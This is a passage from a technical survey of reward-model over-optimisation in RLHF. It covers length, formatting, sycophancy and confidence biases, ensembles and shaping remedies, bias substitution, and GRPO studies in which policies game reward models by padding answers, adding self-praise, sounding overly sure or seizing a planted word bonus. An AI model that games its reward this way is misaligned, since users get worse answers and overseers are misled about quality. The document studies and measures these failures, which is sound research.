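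The penalty also restrains the policy less than the formula for the ideal policy implies, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They changed a reward model so that it valued formatting more, and measured how much more formatting the policy eventually used. Quadrupling the penalty's coefficient only roughly halved this increase, whereas the formula implies it should have fallen to a quarter. In the first 30 steps, the coefficient made almost no difference.

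Early stopping takes no extra compute, but the developer has to know when to stop. The reward model's score can't show this because it rises both before and after quality peaks. The developer needs a second measure of quality, such as blind comparisons of checkpoints by people or by a judge unrelated to the reward model. When quality levels off, as in the 2026 runs, stopping late mostly wastes compute, although the policy may keep learning undesirable behaviors.

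Very short runs can also mislead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on six edited versions of a reward model and ranked the edits by how much rent each produced. The ranking at step 200 was nearly the reverse of the ranking at about step 25, with a correlation of −0.77. When they instead used three other reward models, all trained on more data, the order of the three stayed the same. A short trial is therefore more reliable for choosing between separately trained reward models than for checking a small change to one of them.

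### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

If several reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can expose an overrated response. Suppose three models with comparable scales score two responses:

| Response | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| B | 1.0, 2.0, 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

B still scores higher under the mean, because one model's high score outweighs the lower scores from the others, but A scores higher under the other two rules. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes the last rule as an uncertainty penalty, with a coefficient that sets the weight of the variance. It also explores how to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model, since running several takes more memory and compute.

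*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested such combinations in the gold-model setting. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews the evidence since then and concludes that cautious rules can reduce over-optimisation substantially, especially when the labels are noisy, but that some failures remain because all the models share them. For example, if all three models overrate a confident tone, the variance between their scores will be low.

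This is a serious problem for downloaded models, many of which share a base model or training data. A developer must also put the models' scores on a common scale before taking the minimum, or it will mostly come from whichever model tends to score lowest. Wolf and colleagues found that combining reward models from successive rounds helped little when the models had 70 million parameters, but came close to the results of pooling all the preference data when they had 160 million.

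### Limits on the score

*Reward shaping* changes the score before training uses it. Kwa and colleagues point out that an upper limit on the reward rules out the catastrophe that heavy-tailed errors can cause. If each score first passes through the function σ, the response overrated by 1,000 points counts for at most 1, and writing it one time in 100 adds at most 0.01 to the average.

However, σ shrinks the differences between the scores of good responses. Scores of 6 and 8 become 0.9975 and 0.9997, which leaves the policy little to learn from. GRPO also limits the effect of extreme scores by dividing by the standard deviation, so in a group of 64, no advantage can exceed about 7.9 (the square root of 63). Neither limit helps against the ordinary errors that make quality level off, because an overrated response is still reinforced most strongly in its group.

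Subtracting points for a known fault, such as excessive length, is another form of shaping. It can backfire, as Wang, Du and colleagues found when they compared several remedies on the Qwen policy with the Qwen-based reward model. Two language models judged how often the final policy's answers beat those of the starting policy:

| Remedy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Length penalty | 60.4% |
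| Minimum of two reward models from different families | 61.4% |
| Checks on 2% of responses, severe fine | 67.2% |
| Checks on 5%, no fine | 68.0% |
| Checks on 5%, medium fine | 70.8% |
| Checks on 20%, mild fine | 71.4% |
| Checks on responses where two reward models disagree, medium fine | 73.1% |

A check replaces the training score with the Skywork models' score. The fine is an extra deduction for responses that the training score overrated by an unusual amount. The researchers kept the product of the fine's size and the share of responses checked constant, and found that frequent mild fines worked better than rare severe ones, partly because a rare, very large fine lets a few responses dominate an update. Targeted checks did better than random checks on 5% of responses, but the difference may be due to chance, and the targeted checks covered 8.2% of responses rather than the planned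 5%.

Each run produced about 307,000 responses, so checking even 5% of them means checking about 15,000. That is too many for most developers to have people check, but a stronger and more expensive AI judge could do it.

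## Length, formatting and other features that raise the score

When a policy's score rises but its answers don't improve, something else about the answers must be changing. In the runs by Wang, Du and colleagues, length and a few visible features, such as headings and lists of resources, accounted for up to half of the score increase that better answers didn't explain. People do sometimes want a longer answer or a list, so a developer has to find out when a reward model rewards such a feature too much, and then correct it without introducing a new error.

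### How length comes to earn points

Suppose 100 preference pairs each contain a longer and a shorter answer. Readers always pick the one that covers more of the question, or pick at random if both cover the same amount.

| Pairs | Answer that covers more | Longer answer wins | Shorter answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | The longer | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | The shorter | 0 | 20 |
| 30 | Neither | 15 | 15 |
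| 100 | | 65 | 35 |

Longer answers win 65 of the 100 pairs, although no reader cares about length. A reward model that judged coverage perfectly would give no points for length, because length makes no difference in the 30 pairs with equal coverage. But coverage is harder to judge than length. If the model identifies the more complete answer in only half of the 70 pairs that have one, it can use only length to predict the winner in the other 65 pairs. The longer answer wins 40 of those, so the loss is lowest when the model gives the longer answer an extra log(40/25), or 0.47 points.

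Those points make the model more accurate on data like these, so an ordinary accuracy test would count them as an improvement. They become a problem in training, because a policy can add words without covering more. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy is about 110 times as likely to write a padded answer as an equally complete short one, if the starting model wrote both equally often. In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues call traits like this "survivor features", meaning traits that survive when many standards are compressed into one number.

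A few preference pairs that favor a format are enough to bias a reward model toward it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed all samples with lists from a training set. The resulting reward model scored a response with a list above the same response without it 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the version with the list won, so that they made up 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. For bold text, the same share of added pairs raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

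### Telling a bias from a preference

A correlation between score and length is weak evidence of bias, since the longer answers may be better. A stricter test changes only one feature, for instance by deleting the headings, and scores both versions. Even then, a gap isn't necessarily a bias, because headings can make an answer easier to read, so people also need to compare the two versions. If 60% of them choose the one with headings, the Bradley-Terry gap should be 0.41 points, and a reward model's gap of 3 points is about seven times too large.

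The studies below use easier substitutes for those human judgements, such as holding the correctness of an answer fixed or consulting stronger reward models. But people do sometimes prefer more detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length. Both methods more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

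### Length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three second-generation Skywork models, an 8B model from Ai2, and an older, smaller one built on DeBERTa. For each of a set of school maths problems, they collected a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). Padding should not affect how often a reward model ranks the correct solution above the wrong one.

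Padding a solution greatly raised its score from the DeBERTa model. Several newer models had the opposite bias and more often scored the wrong solution above the correct one when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the old preference for long answers.

The direction of the length preference also depends on the prompts. On general requests from AlpacaEval, Lamparth and colleagues found that the Skywork models gave slightly higher scores to longer responses to the same prompt, with correlations of about 0.07 to 0.13. The Ai2 model slightly favored shorter ones, with a correlation of −0.06. These correlations are weak, but training can amplify a weak tendency over hundreds of steps. Wang, Du and colleagues saw responses grow from 218 to 847 tokens in one of the combinations they trained, and associated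 30% of the rent with length.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took 200 responses with each kind of formatting, removed that formatting, and had several models compare the two versions. The table shows how often the version with the formatting won, counting a tie as half a win. A model with no preference between the versions would score about 50%.

| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links | Affirmative tone |
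|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 98% | 51% | 55% | 27% | 29% |
| FsfairX 8B | 96% | 69% | 15% | 65% | 60% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 78% | 84% | 28% | 62% | 31% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 90% | 76% | 87% | 87% | 89% |

All three reward models gave higher scores to responses with bold text, but they differed on links and tone, and none clearly favoured emojis. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove known biases. This training reduced the preference for bold text but strengthened the preference for lists.

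A win rate shows how consistently a feature raises the score, but not by how much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of formatting on a small Qwen-based reward model's scores by deleting it from 18,537 responses. Removing headings and bold text lowered the average score by 0.17 standard deviations, removing list markers lowered it by 0.03, and removing all of these lowered it by 0.49. Each kind of formatting therefore adds less to the score when the response already has the other.

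Formatting accounted for 35% of the rent when Wang, Du and colleagues trained a Qwen policy on this type of reward model, but at most 4% with a Llama-based one. Best-of-N showed no such effect, so the policy learned to use this formatting during training. The researchers also found more formatting after preference training in three published model series, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Formatting did not increase further when the developers switched to verifiable rewards.

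### Agreement and confidence

To measure *sycophancy*, or undue agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues chose questions on which each reward model scored the correct option highest. They then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt. Ideally, the model would side with every correct suggestion and no wrong ones.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
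|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

A reward model that fails to penalise sycophancy does not necessarily make a policy more sycophantic. In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, the reward models used in training gave answers that adopted a user's mistake about the same scores as answers that didn't, while stronger reward models scored the sycophantic answers 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The policies had nothing to gain from agreeing more, and they remained about as sycophantic as before.

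The evidence that a confident tone raises the score is clearer. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without this hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained to maximise such a score is therefore rewarded for sounding sure, whether or not it is right.

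Many more features like these probably raise scores. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit that compared the Skywork Llama 8B reward model's scores with an LLM judge's verdicts. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 candidate features that the judge penalised, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

### What happens when one bias goes

Removing the reward for one feature can increase the incentive for another. Suppose a policy answers a question about a date and adds "though I'm not certain". The reward model adds 0.3 points for the extra words and subtracts 0.4 for the doubt, so the hedge lowers the score by 0.1. If a developer removes the reward for length, the hedge lowers the score by 0.4, and training discourages it four times as strongly. Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of side effect *reward bias substitution*.

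In the test, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct was trained with GRPO on scores from the Skywork Llama 8B reward model, with points subtracted for every 100 tokens in a response. The table shows averages over four 600-step runs per setting.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
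| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The stronger penalty shortened the answers as intended, with no apparent harm to the policy's score on a multiple-choice exam. But the policy got far more trivia questions wrong, and its stated confidence in its answers rose slightly. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

Accuracy did fall, although the size of the drop is uncertain (the 95% interval for the last trivia figure runs from 29% to 52%). The evidence for the explanation is weaker, because stated confidence rose by only four points and the researchers did not check whether sounding sure earned the policy more reward. Refusals would also lower accuracy, and the researchers did not count them, though they consider this explanation unlikely. The eight-point penalty was also heavy, about as large as the typical gap between a chosen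 and a rejected response that *reward-lens* measured for a Skywork model.

Their theorem doesn't depend on this experiment. It states that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. The proof uses a score that adds up length, one other irrelevant feature and quality. The correction removes length. The result depends on how length is related to the other two in the policy's own responses. With β at 1 and all three measured in standard deviations, it works out like this:

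| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with the other feature | Change in quality | Change in the other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

All four rows have the same scores before and after the correction and the same test set, so every benchmark result is identical. Only the starting policy differs. If its longer answers are usually better, removing the reward for length lowers quality.

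Lamparth and colleagues classify the third row as harmful substitution, even though the other irrelevant feature becomes less common, because their definition counts any change. That is broader than the word "substitution" suggests. The other feature can increase only if it is negatively correlated with length. Confidence may be, since hedges add words.

To detect such effects, a developer has to measure the policy's quality after optimisation, as well as the features that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none had been published with enough evidence to rule out substitution, and that no study had measured the trained policy's confidence.

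### Four kinds of remedy

**Length penalties**, the remedy used in the GRPO experiment, apply equally to every prompt, including those that need a long answer. In the comparison by Wang, Du and colleagues, the penalty that lowered the win rate cut answers to 152 tokens, and the judges may have favoured longer ones.

Balanced data contains as many pairs won by the longer answer as by the shorter one. In the example with 100 pairs, a developer could balance the data by randomly dropping 30 of the 65 pairs that the longer answer won. Among pairs with equal coverage, the longer answer's wins would fall from 15 to about 8, while the shorter answer would still have 15. A reward model that judged coverage perfectly would learn from this data to deduct 0.62 points for length, even though readers don't care about length. Balancing removes the overall correlation between length and winning by penalising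 length among equally good answers, which may be why some newer models prefer short ones.

In one test that Lamparth and colleagues cite, balancing lowered a reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. In another, GPT-4o picked the policy trained with the balanced reward model in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 45%. The balanced policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. Neither test tracked other features, so substitution may have contributed to the worse results.

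**Regressing the feature out** means estimating how the score rises with length and subtracting that trend. A published version fits one curve to responses from many prompts. Lamparth and colleagues tested it on 512 AlpacaEval prompts with 64 responses each. Across all responses, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, all three Skywork models went from scoring longer answers slightly higher to scoring them lower, with correlations between −0.23 and −0.07 afterwards.

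The curve mixes the effect of length with differences between prompts. If requests for essays get long answers and high scores, while trivia questions get short answers and low scores, the curve includes that difference in the effect of length. Subtracting the curve then penalises the longer of two essays. GRPO and best-of-N only compare answers to the same prompt, so the difference between prompts didn't need correcting. For the Ai2 model, the correction lowered best-of-64 accuracy on maths problems from 71.5% to 67.9%.

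Fein and colleagues remove the feature inside the reward model instead. They subtract the average hidden state for short answers from the average for long answers to the same questions, scale the result to a direction *p* of length 1, and delete that direction before the reward head computes the score:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

On AlpacaEval, this cut the average size of the correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. In length-adjusted comparisons, the new best-of-64 picks won against the old ones 51.5% to 54.4% of the time for four of the five reward models, but only 46.2% of the time for the Ai2 model. The method also reduced the bias against hedging, but it failed for sycophancy. Whenever it made a reward model side less often with wrong suggestions, it had another harmful effect, such as making the model agree less often with correct ones. Nobody has yet tested how a policy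 trained on these corrected scores behaves.

**Causal augmentation** adds training pairs designed so that irrelevant features no longer predict the winner. One method reuses responses with prompts they were not written for, so that polished but off-topic answers lose and polish alone stops being a reliable sign of quality. Lamparth and colleagues summarise results in which DPO with such a reward model achieved a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for an ordinary reward model, and produced shorter answers. The reward model's accuracy on reasoning items fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

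In principle, this approach is less vulnerable to substitution because it acts on many features at once, including some the developer hasn't thought of. It can't help with features that depend on the prompt, such as agreement with what the user said. The win rates come from a single policy family, and length was the only side effect the researchers tracked in the trained policy.

### Forecasting the effect of an edit

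Wang, Zhang and colleagues offer a way to look for side effects before training. A developer samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the old and the new reward model, and checks which features go along with the change in score. The forecast for a feature is

$$\Delta s\;\approx\;\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r)\big]$$

Here *f* is the amount of the feature in a response, Δ*r* is the new score minus the old one, and Δ*s* is the expected change in the average amount of the feature. The covariance is across responses to the same prompt, and κ reflects how far training moves the policy.

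Suppose a policy writes answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and only the two longest have headings. The reward is then edited to subtract one point from answers with headings. The covariance between length and the change in score is −50, so answers should get shorter, even though the edit doesn't take length into account. If the two shortest answers had the headings instead, the covariance would be +50, and answers should get longer.

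To test this, the researchers retrained a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on labels altered to raise or lower the score for four features: headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. They made eight edited versions and an unedited control, then trained six starting policies on each for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs. They fixed the forecasts in advance.

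In two of the eight versions, length grew out of control, and 30% of responses in one and 48% in the other reached the maximum. Both edits had raised the points for summaries and lowered those for headings. For the other six versions, the covariance method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast. It explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length, compared with 50% for a simpler forecast based only on how many points each listed feature gained or lost. The difference came mostly from length, where the covariance method explained 84% of the change and the simpler forecast explained 7%.

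The method also worked when the researchers replaced the reward model with better ones, trained on more data. It explained 66% of the response without refitting. Formatting and length increased after all three replacements, but quality, as measured by two Skywork models, also rose, which means that more formatting is not proof of harm.

Quality itself is harder to forecast. With rent as the feature, the same formula ranked the six edits almost perfectly over the first 30 steps (a correlation of 0.94), but it did not predict the later reversal in their ranking. The researchers recommend recalculating the covariance at a later checkpoint, particularly after an edit that makes a common feature less rewarding. The formula is an easy first check for substitution because it needs only about 16 responses per prompt and can include features such as refusals or stated confidence. However, the evidence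 so far comes from one small policy and closely related reward models.

### Judges with the same preferences

Developers often use an LLM judge to check whether training has worked. If the judge and the reward model favour the same features, a policy that exploits those features will appear to have improved. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 90% of otherwise identical pairs, so a policy that learned only to add bold text could win about 90% of comparisons with its earlier version.

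People share only some of these preferences. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues examined, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. In GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239. In both datasets, winning answers also had more bold text and lists than losing ones, but only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

*Length-controlled evaluation* tries to remove the advantage of longer answers. In simplified form, it fits the judge's choices with

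$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(a+b\,d)$$

where *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, *b* is the judge's preference for length, and *a* is what remains. It then reports σ(*a*), the estimated win rate if both answers were equally long. Suppose a policy wins 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to a total of 0.41, and its extra length contributes 0.5. That leaves −0.09 for *a*, and the adjusted win rate is 48%. The apparent improvement has disappeared.

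Adjusting win rates for length doesn't fully remove its effect. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which researchers changed only the length they requested from a model, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval still varied between 23% and 29%. The adjustment can also unfairly penalize a policy whose answers are longer because they contain more useful information. It doesn't correct for bold text, a confident tone or invented details. A developer can control for formatting by stripping the markup from both policies' answers and comparing them again, but has to check the answers against facts to account for a confident tone and invented details.

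## What happens when models are trained on open-ended tasks with these scores

The most direct way to test whether a reward model's score is fit to be maximised is to train a policy to maximise it and read the answers. Two 2025 studies used GRPO to train policies on a ready-made general reward model, and their results seem to conflict. Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton report large gains on chat benchmarks. Li and colleagues at the University of Maryland found that people rated the policy's answers lower after training than before.

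### Gains on chat benchmarks

Bhaskar and colleagues started from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They fine-tuned each on about 6,000 example answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, training one copy to write only the answer and another to reason about the request first. They then trained the models with GRPO for 120 steps on 7,560 requests, with eight responses per request, a limit of 4,096 tokens and a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). The reward was the score from a first-generation Skywork 8B model, whose input included the answer but not the reasoning.

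The chat average in the table combines three benchmarks that language models judge. WildBench compares each answer with one from GPT-4, and its scores range from −100 to 100. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores range from 0 to 100 and are adjusted for length or style. For creative writing, GPT-4.1 graded story chapters from 0 to 100.

| Starting model | Reasons first | Chat average before GRPO | After | Creative writing before GRPO | After |
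|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 7.1 | 32.1 | 75.2 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 11.5 | 35.4 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | No | 18.5 | 35.8 | 78.5 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Yes | 19.4 | 44.0 | 78.7 | 84.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 12.0 | 31.0 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 18.8 | 34.7 | 69.5 | 65.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | No | 17.1 | 31.8 | 65.4 | 72.6 |
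| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Yes | 21.1 | 39.2 | 71.0 | 75.6 |

Every policy's average chat score rose by at least 14 points. The average somewhat overstates the gains because WildBench's scale is twice as wide as the others. For the first policy in the table, WildBench accounts for 58% of the improvement, but that policy's AlpacaEval win rate also rose from 26.8% to 46.7%.

A control experiment shows that reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the gains. When the team trained the reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B for 120 steps on maths problems with checkable answers, its WildBench score hardly changed, going from −1.6 to −1.8. Training on chat prompts with the Skywork score as the reward raised it to 38.1, and training on a mix of chat and maths raised it to 33.2.

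Creative writing improved for six of the eight policies and got worse for the two built on the Qwen base model. The same two improved by almost 8 points with PPO instead of GRPO, so the reward model can't be the only reason for the decline.

### Skills that got worse

IFEval tests whether a model obeys simple constraints, such as not using commas, which a program can check. GRPO lowered the IFEval score of seven of the eight policies. The reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 72.3 to 57.1. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drops to the reward model, because models trained on preferences have difficulty detecting whether a response obeys such a constraint. This is consistent with results from Liu and colleagues, in which a first-generation Skywork 8B model scored only 42.5 on REWARDBENCH 2's questions about precise instructions.

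The Princeton team also repeated the Llama 3.1 8B runs with two other reward models. The REWARDBENCH 2 scores in this table come from Liu and colleagues, and the last two columns show results for the policy that reasons first. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of a 57-subject general knowledge test.

| Reward model | REWARDBENCH 2 | Chat, no reasoning | Chat, with reasoning | Creative writing | MMLU-Redux |
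|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | – | 7.1 | 11.5 | 75.1 | 61.1 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 66.5 | 8.8 | 14.8 | 63.3 | 54.6 |
| Skywork 8B, first generation | 71.8 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 80.9 | 61.7 |
| Skywork 8B, second generation | 84.1 | 33.1 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 47.7 |

The policies' chat scores follow the same order as their reward models' benchmark scores, but the gaps are not proportional. The reward model 5 points above ArmoRM on the benchmark produced a policy that scored about 21 points higher in chat, while the next 12 benchmark points came with fewer than 4 more chat points. ArmoRM's scores lie close together, which could slow learning, but the policy trained on them clearly changed. Its creative writing score fell by almost 12 points. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 29.7% to 43.3% while its WildBench score fell from −1.6 to −5.9, so two benchmarks judged by language models give conflicting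 results on whether training with ArmoRM helped.

Training with the second-generation Skywork reward model gave the best chat scores and the worst general knowledge score. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strong reward model can preserve performance outside chat. Their results support this on tests of rare facts and precise instructions, where scores rose by about 3 points each, but not on MMLU-Redux, the general knowledge test. The policy may have lost knowledge, or it may have stopped giving answers in the form the test expects. The drop isn't specific to this reward model, because training with the first-generation model gave a score of 50.7 with prompts from UltraFeedback. These appear to be single runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

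Reward models also work less well on text that doesn't resemble a finished answer. When the Skywork model scored the reasoning and the answer together, the policy averaged 36.4 across the study's seven main benchmarks, compared with 42.1 when the Skywork model scored only the answer.

### A planted flaw and some natural ones

To see how quickly a policy exploits an error, Bhaskar and colleagues added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation, to the score of any response containing the word "absolutely". This is how often the word appeared in the policies' responses:

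| Training step | No reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

If the word appeared in 1% of responses, only about 8% of groups of eight would include it. Yet after 70 steps, almost every response from the reasoning policy contained it. A reward model's real errors may be harder to exploit than a bonus for a single word, but a bonus of this size is not extreme, and 100 steps is a short run.

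The team also looked for habits the policies learned from the unaltered Skywork score. The table shows how these habits changed during GRPO, averaged over AlpacaEval and WildBench prompts.

| Habit | No reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per answer | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Answers ending with an offer to continue | +18 percentage points | +23 percentage points |
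| Answers that praise themselves | +11 percentage points | +22 percentage points |

Longer answers and bullet points may help the reader, but an opening such as "Here is a comprehensive response" adds no information. The reasoning policy relied less on bullet points and more on this kind of self-praise, so a check for familiar formatting tricks would have missed part of what it learned.

### Fifty prompts with human raters

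In a small blind test in the Princeton study, people ranked three models' answers to 50 WildBench prompts. The models were the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the trained Llama 3.1 8B, and Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. People preferred the reasoning version to the non-reasoning one in 62% of cases and to the 70B model in 60%.

However, they also preferred the 70B model to the non-reasoning version, by 60% to 40%, whereas the language model judges had ranked the non-reasoning version higher (33.2 to 16.3 on WildBench). With only 50 prompts, the margin of error on each percentage is about 14 points, so none of these preferences is certain. The test also left out the policies before GRPO, so it gives no direct evidence that people like the answers better after training on the Skywork score.

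### Long answers that a judge liked and people didn't

Li and colleagues made that comparison by training Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on about 29,500 prompts. The prompts were questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, general instructions, and requests that a language model had written to fit existing documents. Responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long.

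One of their rewards was the score of GRM-LLaMA-3B. Another came from PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model that the team had trained to rate an answer against a reference answer. GPT-4 and human raters then graded the results from 1 to 5. These are the figures for the 3B policy, with a much larger Qwen model for comparison:

| Model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer | Answers with Markdown |
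|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B before GRPO | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 29% |
| Trained with GRM-LLaMA-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 67% |
| Trained with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 81% |
| Trained with ROUGE | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 22% |
| Qwen 72B | 4.13 | 3.61 | 220 | 47% |

GPT-4 rated the policies trained with GRM-LLaMA-3B and PrefBERT about equally, although it was instructed to value conciseness and be harsh. Human raters put the GRM-LLaMA-3B policy well below the untrained model and the PrefBERT policy slightly above it. According to Li and colleagues, the GRM-LLaMA-3B score rose mainly with length. By step 60 the policy was writing up to the 1,024-token limit, and the score stopped rising. An English text of 710 words comes close to that limit, so it probably cut off many answers. This would explain why the raters found them wordy and incomplete. Formatting seems to have done less harm, since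 the PrefBERT policy used even more of it and the raters often praised its readability.

The human ratings have several weaknesses. Four of the study's own authors rated the answers to 150 prompts. The rating tool hid the models' names, but a 700-word answer is easy to recognise among 200-word ones. The raters also may not have checked facts. When a prompt asked who a certain man was, one model described him as an actor in Kannada films, another as an actor in Malayalam films, and a third as the founder of a furniture company. The published analysis praises the third answer, from PrefBERT's policy, for its depth, although at most one of the two occupations is likely to be right.

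Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. PrefBERT's overall human rating is 3.36, which can't be an average of its ratings on the three sets of prompts because those are all higher (3.5 to 3.6). GRM-LLaMA-3B's policy has a higher overall win rate than the untrained model (14.8% to 12.6%), although its win rate is lower on all three sets.

GRM-LLaMA-3B's policy was rated low more consistently. It scored 2.3 against 3.3 on the Reddit questions, 2.5 against 3.3 on the document-based requests, and 2.75 against 3.2 on general instructions. But on general instructions, 47.5% of its answers received a 4 or 5, compared with 30% of the untrained model's, so the raters liked some of the long answers very much.

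PrefBERT's success is weaker evidence than GRM-LLaMA-3B's failure. GPT-4, which did the automatic evaluation, also had the reference answers, so PrefBERT was trained to judge in much the same way as GPT-4. The reference answers averaged 185 words, which probably discouraged very long responses, whereas GRM-LLaMA-3B scored responses without reference answers.

### Another laboratory, the same reward model

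Liu and colleagues ran their own training experiments when they released the second-generation Skywork models. The table shows averages over four benchmarks: two versions of Arena-Hard, WildBench, and MT-Bench, which tests conversation. These averages aren't comparable with the Princeton ones.

| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen 2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (after supervised fine-tuning) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
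| Skywork 8B, first generation | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork 27B, first generation | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork 4B, second generation (Qwen) | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork 8B, second generation (Llama) | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| None (the official instruction-tuned model) | 40.2 | 51.2 |

With the best reward model, both policies scored slightly higher than the versions Meta and Alibaba had tuned on far more data. The first-generation 8B reward model lowered the Llama policy's average by 1.6 points, even though Bhaskar and colleagues gained about 25 points by training a Llama 3.1 8B policy with what appears to be the same reward model. A reward model that works in one training run may therefore not work in another, even with the same base model.

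The prompts may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues used difficult prompts from their own pool of preference data, while the Princeton team used ordinary chatbot requests. When the Princeton team instead used a random sample from a broader collection with many maths and jailbreak prompts, the reasoning policy's chat average fell from 35.4 to 25.5. Taking prompts from the preference pool may also have favoured the second-generation models, which were probably trained on many of them.

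The paper also includes a human evaluation of the reward models, but not of the policies. The second-generation 8B model matched human preferences on 81.2% of held-out pairs, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. A reward model can do well on such pairs and still produce a poor policy when used for training, so this result doesn't fill the gap in the Princeton evidence.

### Why the two main studies disagree

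The preference data can't account for much of the difference, because GRM-LLaMA-3B and the first Skywork 8B model were trained on versions of the same 80,000 pairs. The reward models differ in size, and GRM-LLaMA-3B was also trained with the text-generation objective described earlier. The smaller model may have relied more on length because it was worse at judging content, but neither study tested this by swapping in the other's reward model.

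The length limit for the Princeton policies was four times that for the Maryland ones, but the Princeton answers grew by only about 170 words, while the Maryland answers grew by more than 500. The tighter limit therefore didn't prevent the growth, and it probably made the damage worse, because a policy that fills all the available space can't finish its answers.

The harm done by a reward model that slightly overrates length also depends on the prompt. It would be small when a user asks a chatbot for a travel plan, which can justify a long response, and larger when a Reddit question asks for a simple explanation, which usually can't.

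The two studies differ most in who compared the trained policy with its starting point. Language models did so in both studies and rated the trained policy clearly better. People did so only in the Maryland study, and they rated it worse. If Li and colleagues had relied on GPT-4 alone, they would have reported a success for GRM-LLaMA-3B, because GPT-4's score rose from 3.59 to 3.99.

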